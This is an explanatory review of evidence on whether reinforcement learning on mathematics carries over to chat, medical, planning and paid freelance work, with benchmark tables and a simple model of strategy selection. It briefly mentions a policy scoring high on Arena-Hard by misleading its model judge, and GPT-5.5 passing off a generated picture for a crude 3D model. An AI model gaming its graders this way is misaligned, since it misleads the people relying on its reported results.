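The easiest way to measure carry-over is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved as much in other areas, and gains carried over better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by imitation.

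Those models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers, and the others imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. On four tests that put less emphasis on reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 45.7% to 53.2%, while imitating long reasoning lowered it to 21.1%.

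Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the reinforcement learning with the same base model and mathematics data, and added Google's Gemma 3 12B. The table gives scores before and after training in both studies:

| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
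| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| HEAD-QA (medical questions) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Some of the apparent spillover depends on how the researchers tested the base model. On the planning test, Huan and colleagues measured a gain of 54.7 points. Cheng and colleagues measured a gain of 11.8 points, but their starting score for the same base model was more than 40 points higher. The very low starting scores on CoQA may have a similar cause, since base models often fail to give answers in the expected form.

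In medicine, Qwen gained one to three points and Gemma lost half a point. Scores for following instructions and spotting false content rose slightly in the first study but fell by more than six points in the second. Qwen's score also fell from 74.0% to 66.3% on WildGuardTest, which measures whether a model refuses the right requests. Reinforcement learning on mathematics did less damage than imitation on most of these tests in both studies, but it doesn't reliably improve other abilities.

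Carry-over is uneven even among subjects with answer keys. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on mathematics before science raised the science score by 2.5 points compared with training on science alone, while training on mathematics afterwards lowered it by 12.9. Training on other subjects barely helped with puzzles.

Larger coding runs seem to transfer better, though to tasks more like those in training. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks built by experts. The model improved by 4.7 to 20.0 points on all six outside benchmarks, four of which came out after the team had collected its training data. One benchmark required hours of continuous work, much longer than any training task. This is good evidence that persistence and orderly working habits carry over from one kind of programming to another, but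 it is little evidence about advice or taste.

### Why the same training can help and harm

Cheng and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before training and another 16 after. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 earlier answers for the same question.

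In their mathematical model, training on one subject selects a set of favoured strategies for questions in another. The model then chooses among these in the same proportions as before and drops the rest. After long training with a very small KL penalty, the chance of choosing a strategy that works on the new question is

chance = (original probability of strategies that are favoured and work) ÷ (original probability of all favoured strategies)

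Suppose that a model answering patients' questions calculates from the given figures 50% of the time, applies a general rule 20% of the time and asks for missing information 30% of the time. Mathematics problems contain all the information needed to solve them, so training on them might favour the first two responses. If training eliminated the third and kept the first two in proportion, the chance of applying the general rule would rise from 20% to 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29%, which would help when a question calls for that rule. But the chance of asking for missing information would fall from 30% to zero, even when the right response is to ask which other medicines the patient takes.

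Real training rarely removes a strategy completely, and the proof assumes a much simpler system than a language model. But the simplified model explains how spillover can help with one question and harm another even when the reward is correct. It also suggests that judgement-heavy work will benefit where it needs the same approaches as mathematics, and may suffer where it needs different ones.

### From mathematics to open-ended requests

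The tests used by Huan, Cheng and their colleagues mostly have answers that a program can check, so they cannot show whether training on mathematics improves writing or advice. Yin, Fu and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm, varying only the kind of prompt and the reward. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many subjects or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from a verifier or from a reward model without access to a reference answer.

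Like Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval uses a model judge to compare answers with a fixed competitor's, but it corrects for length.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, model as verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
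| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier carried over substantially to chat, producing 45% of chat training's gain on AlpacaEval and 71% of its gain on Arena-Hard. But more checkable data did not close the gap. Another team's model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

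Training directly on 1,000 chat prompts, with a quarter as many steps, had a similar effect to training on 5,000 mathematics problems. The policy scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval, above the result for mathematics. This agrees with Toner's guess that modest collections of examples can be enough in a new field. Her guess also implies that training on checkable tasks should make those examples more effective, but the results on this are mixed. When Yin and colleagues trained on mathematics first and chat second, the policy scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard, slightly better than with chat training alone, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval, well below the score for chat alone.

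Chat training also raised MATH500 scores almost as much as mathematics training did, although the reward model never checked an answer against a key. Perhaps the reward model gives higher scores to sound reasoning. These short runs may also have mainly brought out abilities the base model already had, which almost any sensible reward might do. The results cannot rule out this second explanation, because the main runs did not include a random reward, which had raised Qwen's mathematics scores in other experiments.

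The starting point also matters because a base model has had no training in how to respond to requests. Its AlpacaEval score of 4.3 could rise a lot if it just learned to give complete, orderly answers. Released models can already do that, so further training on mathematics may help them less.

All the open-ended scores also depend on a model judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, chat training's lead over mathematics training shrank from 31.3 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. Chat training still led, so it probably was better at producing answers that judges like. Yin and colleagues did not report the untrained model's scores under Gemini, so the size of the spillover under that judge is unknown. People did not grade the answers either, and Liu and colleagues had shown that a small policy can score very high on Arena-Hard by misleading the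 judge.

### Mathematics and paid work

Released models have had far more training than any of these policies, so their records might show spillover that small experiments miss. Their mathematics scores have risen sharply. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some early answers marked wrong may have been correct.

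Progress on paid work has been slower by the raw numbers. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected real freelance projects, including product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the collection has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators judge whether a client would find each AI result at least as good as what the freelancer delivered.

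The best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark appeared. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the increase comes from better test conditions. Early tests had a total time limit of one hour, while the newer systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it improved. Fable 5 also had $150 per project, three times the usual budget.

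OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers more conventional office work, such as preparing a quotation for medical equipment or answering a query about a pension. Experts choose between the model's work and a professional's without knowing which is which. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared it with the Remote Labor Index and with APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law:

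| Benchmark | Average human time | Who or what grades the work | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 1,320 tasks | 7 hours | Experts, against a professional's work | 74% won or tied (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents, 480 tasks | 2 hours | A model judge with a rubric | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index, 240 projects | 29 hours | People, against a freelancer's work | 15.8% (2026) |

These percentages measure different things. Two equally good workers would each win or tie at least half the time on GDPval, but solving mathematics problems or passing a rubric has no such natural midpoint. The tasks in the Remote Labor Index also tend to produce work that people can judge by looking or listening, whereas GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing and come with clear instructions. Models are generally weak with images and design software, so a low score on freelance projects may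 reflect poor visual skills more than poor judgement.

Even the rates of improvement are hard to compare. Suppose task difficulty in each benchmark follows a bell curve, and a model completes every task below a certain difficulty. The rise from 5% to 97.6% in mathematics then corresponds to about 3.6 standard deviations of difficulty, while the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in freelance work corresponds to just under one. The same improvement in ability would produce both results if freelance projects varied nearly four times as much in difficulty as the mathematics problems.

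This weakens an argument in Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk. The abstract contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code with limited progress where checks are weak or delayed, and includes the 2.5% figure among its results. The best score has since risen more than sixfold. Progress where checks are weak may still be slower than in mathematics, but these benchmarks cannot show that verifiability is the cause.

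High scores would also leave much of professional judgement untested. Brand and Burnham point out that every task in the three benchmarks is a single, fixed request. None requires finding out what the client really wants, asking questions or noticing that a different task would be more useful.

### Persuasion, a soft skill with a countable result

Persuasion is a social skill with no answer key, but its results are easy to measure. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

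The models could have learned to persuade from the vast amount of persuasive writing in their training text, or from rewards for pleasing users, so this result does not show that skill in mathematics carried over into persuasion. Persuasion is unusually easy to measure for a social skill, because a donation arrives soon after the conversation and a program can add up the money. The total raised does not show whether donors were right to give, which is a matter of judgement. Human approval also becomes less dependable as a reward when people have to grade systems that are more persuasive than any expert they are likely to have met.

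### Undisclosed training and unreliable judges

Better performance on professional tasks could come from spillover, direct training on similar tasks, a larger model or better software around it. Outsiders can seldom tell which, because companies rarely disclose what they train on. Toner had this problem with OpenAI's Deep Research, a system that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning on browsing tasks made for the purpose. The system's success could be due to OpenAI finding a way to grade those tasks automatically on a large scale, or to spillover from extensive training on mathematics and code, if the system needed only a little browsing training afterwards.

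Model judges add a further uncertainty. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index that could open the files and inspect them as a client would. The team adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate of about 3% on earlier systems, then tried it on two newer ones:

| System | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
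| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, but it overestimated the new ones by a factor of two to three. In a project to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the geometry to discover this, which current models do poorly. Someone who relied on the judge would have concluded that AI systems were improving at freelance work much faster than they were.

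Judges of office work have similar limits. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agrees with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agree with one another. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a cheaper judge agreed with experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 84%, so the judge could be nearly as good as OpenAI's or not much better than chance.

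A company could measure spillover properly by comparing two copies of a large model, one with extra training on mathematics and code and one without. Experts would grade both copies' work on professional tasks without knowing which copy produced it. The companies that can afford this have little reason to publish the result.
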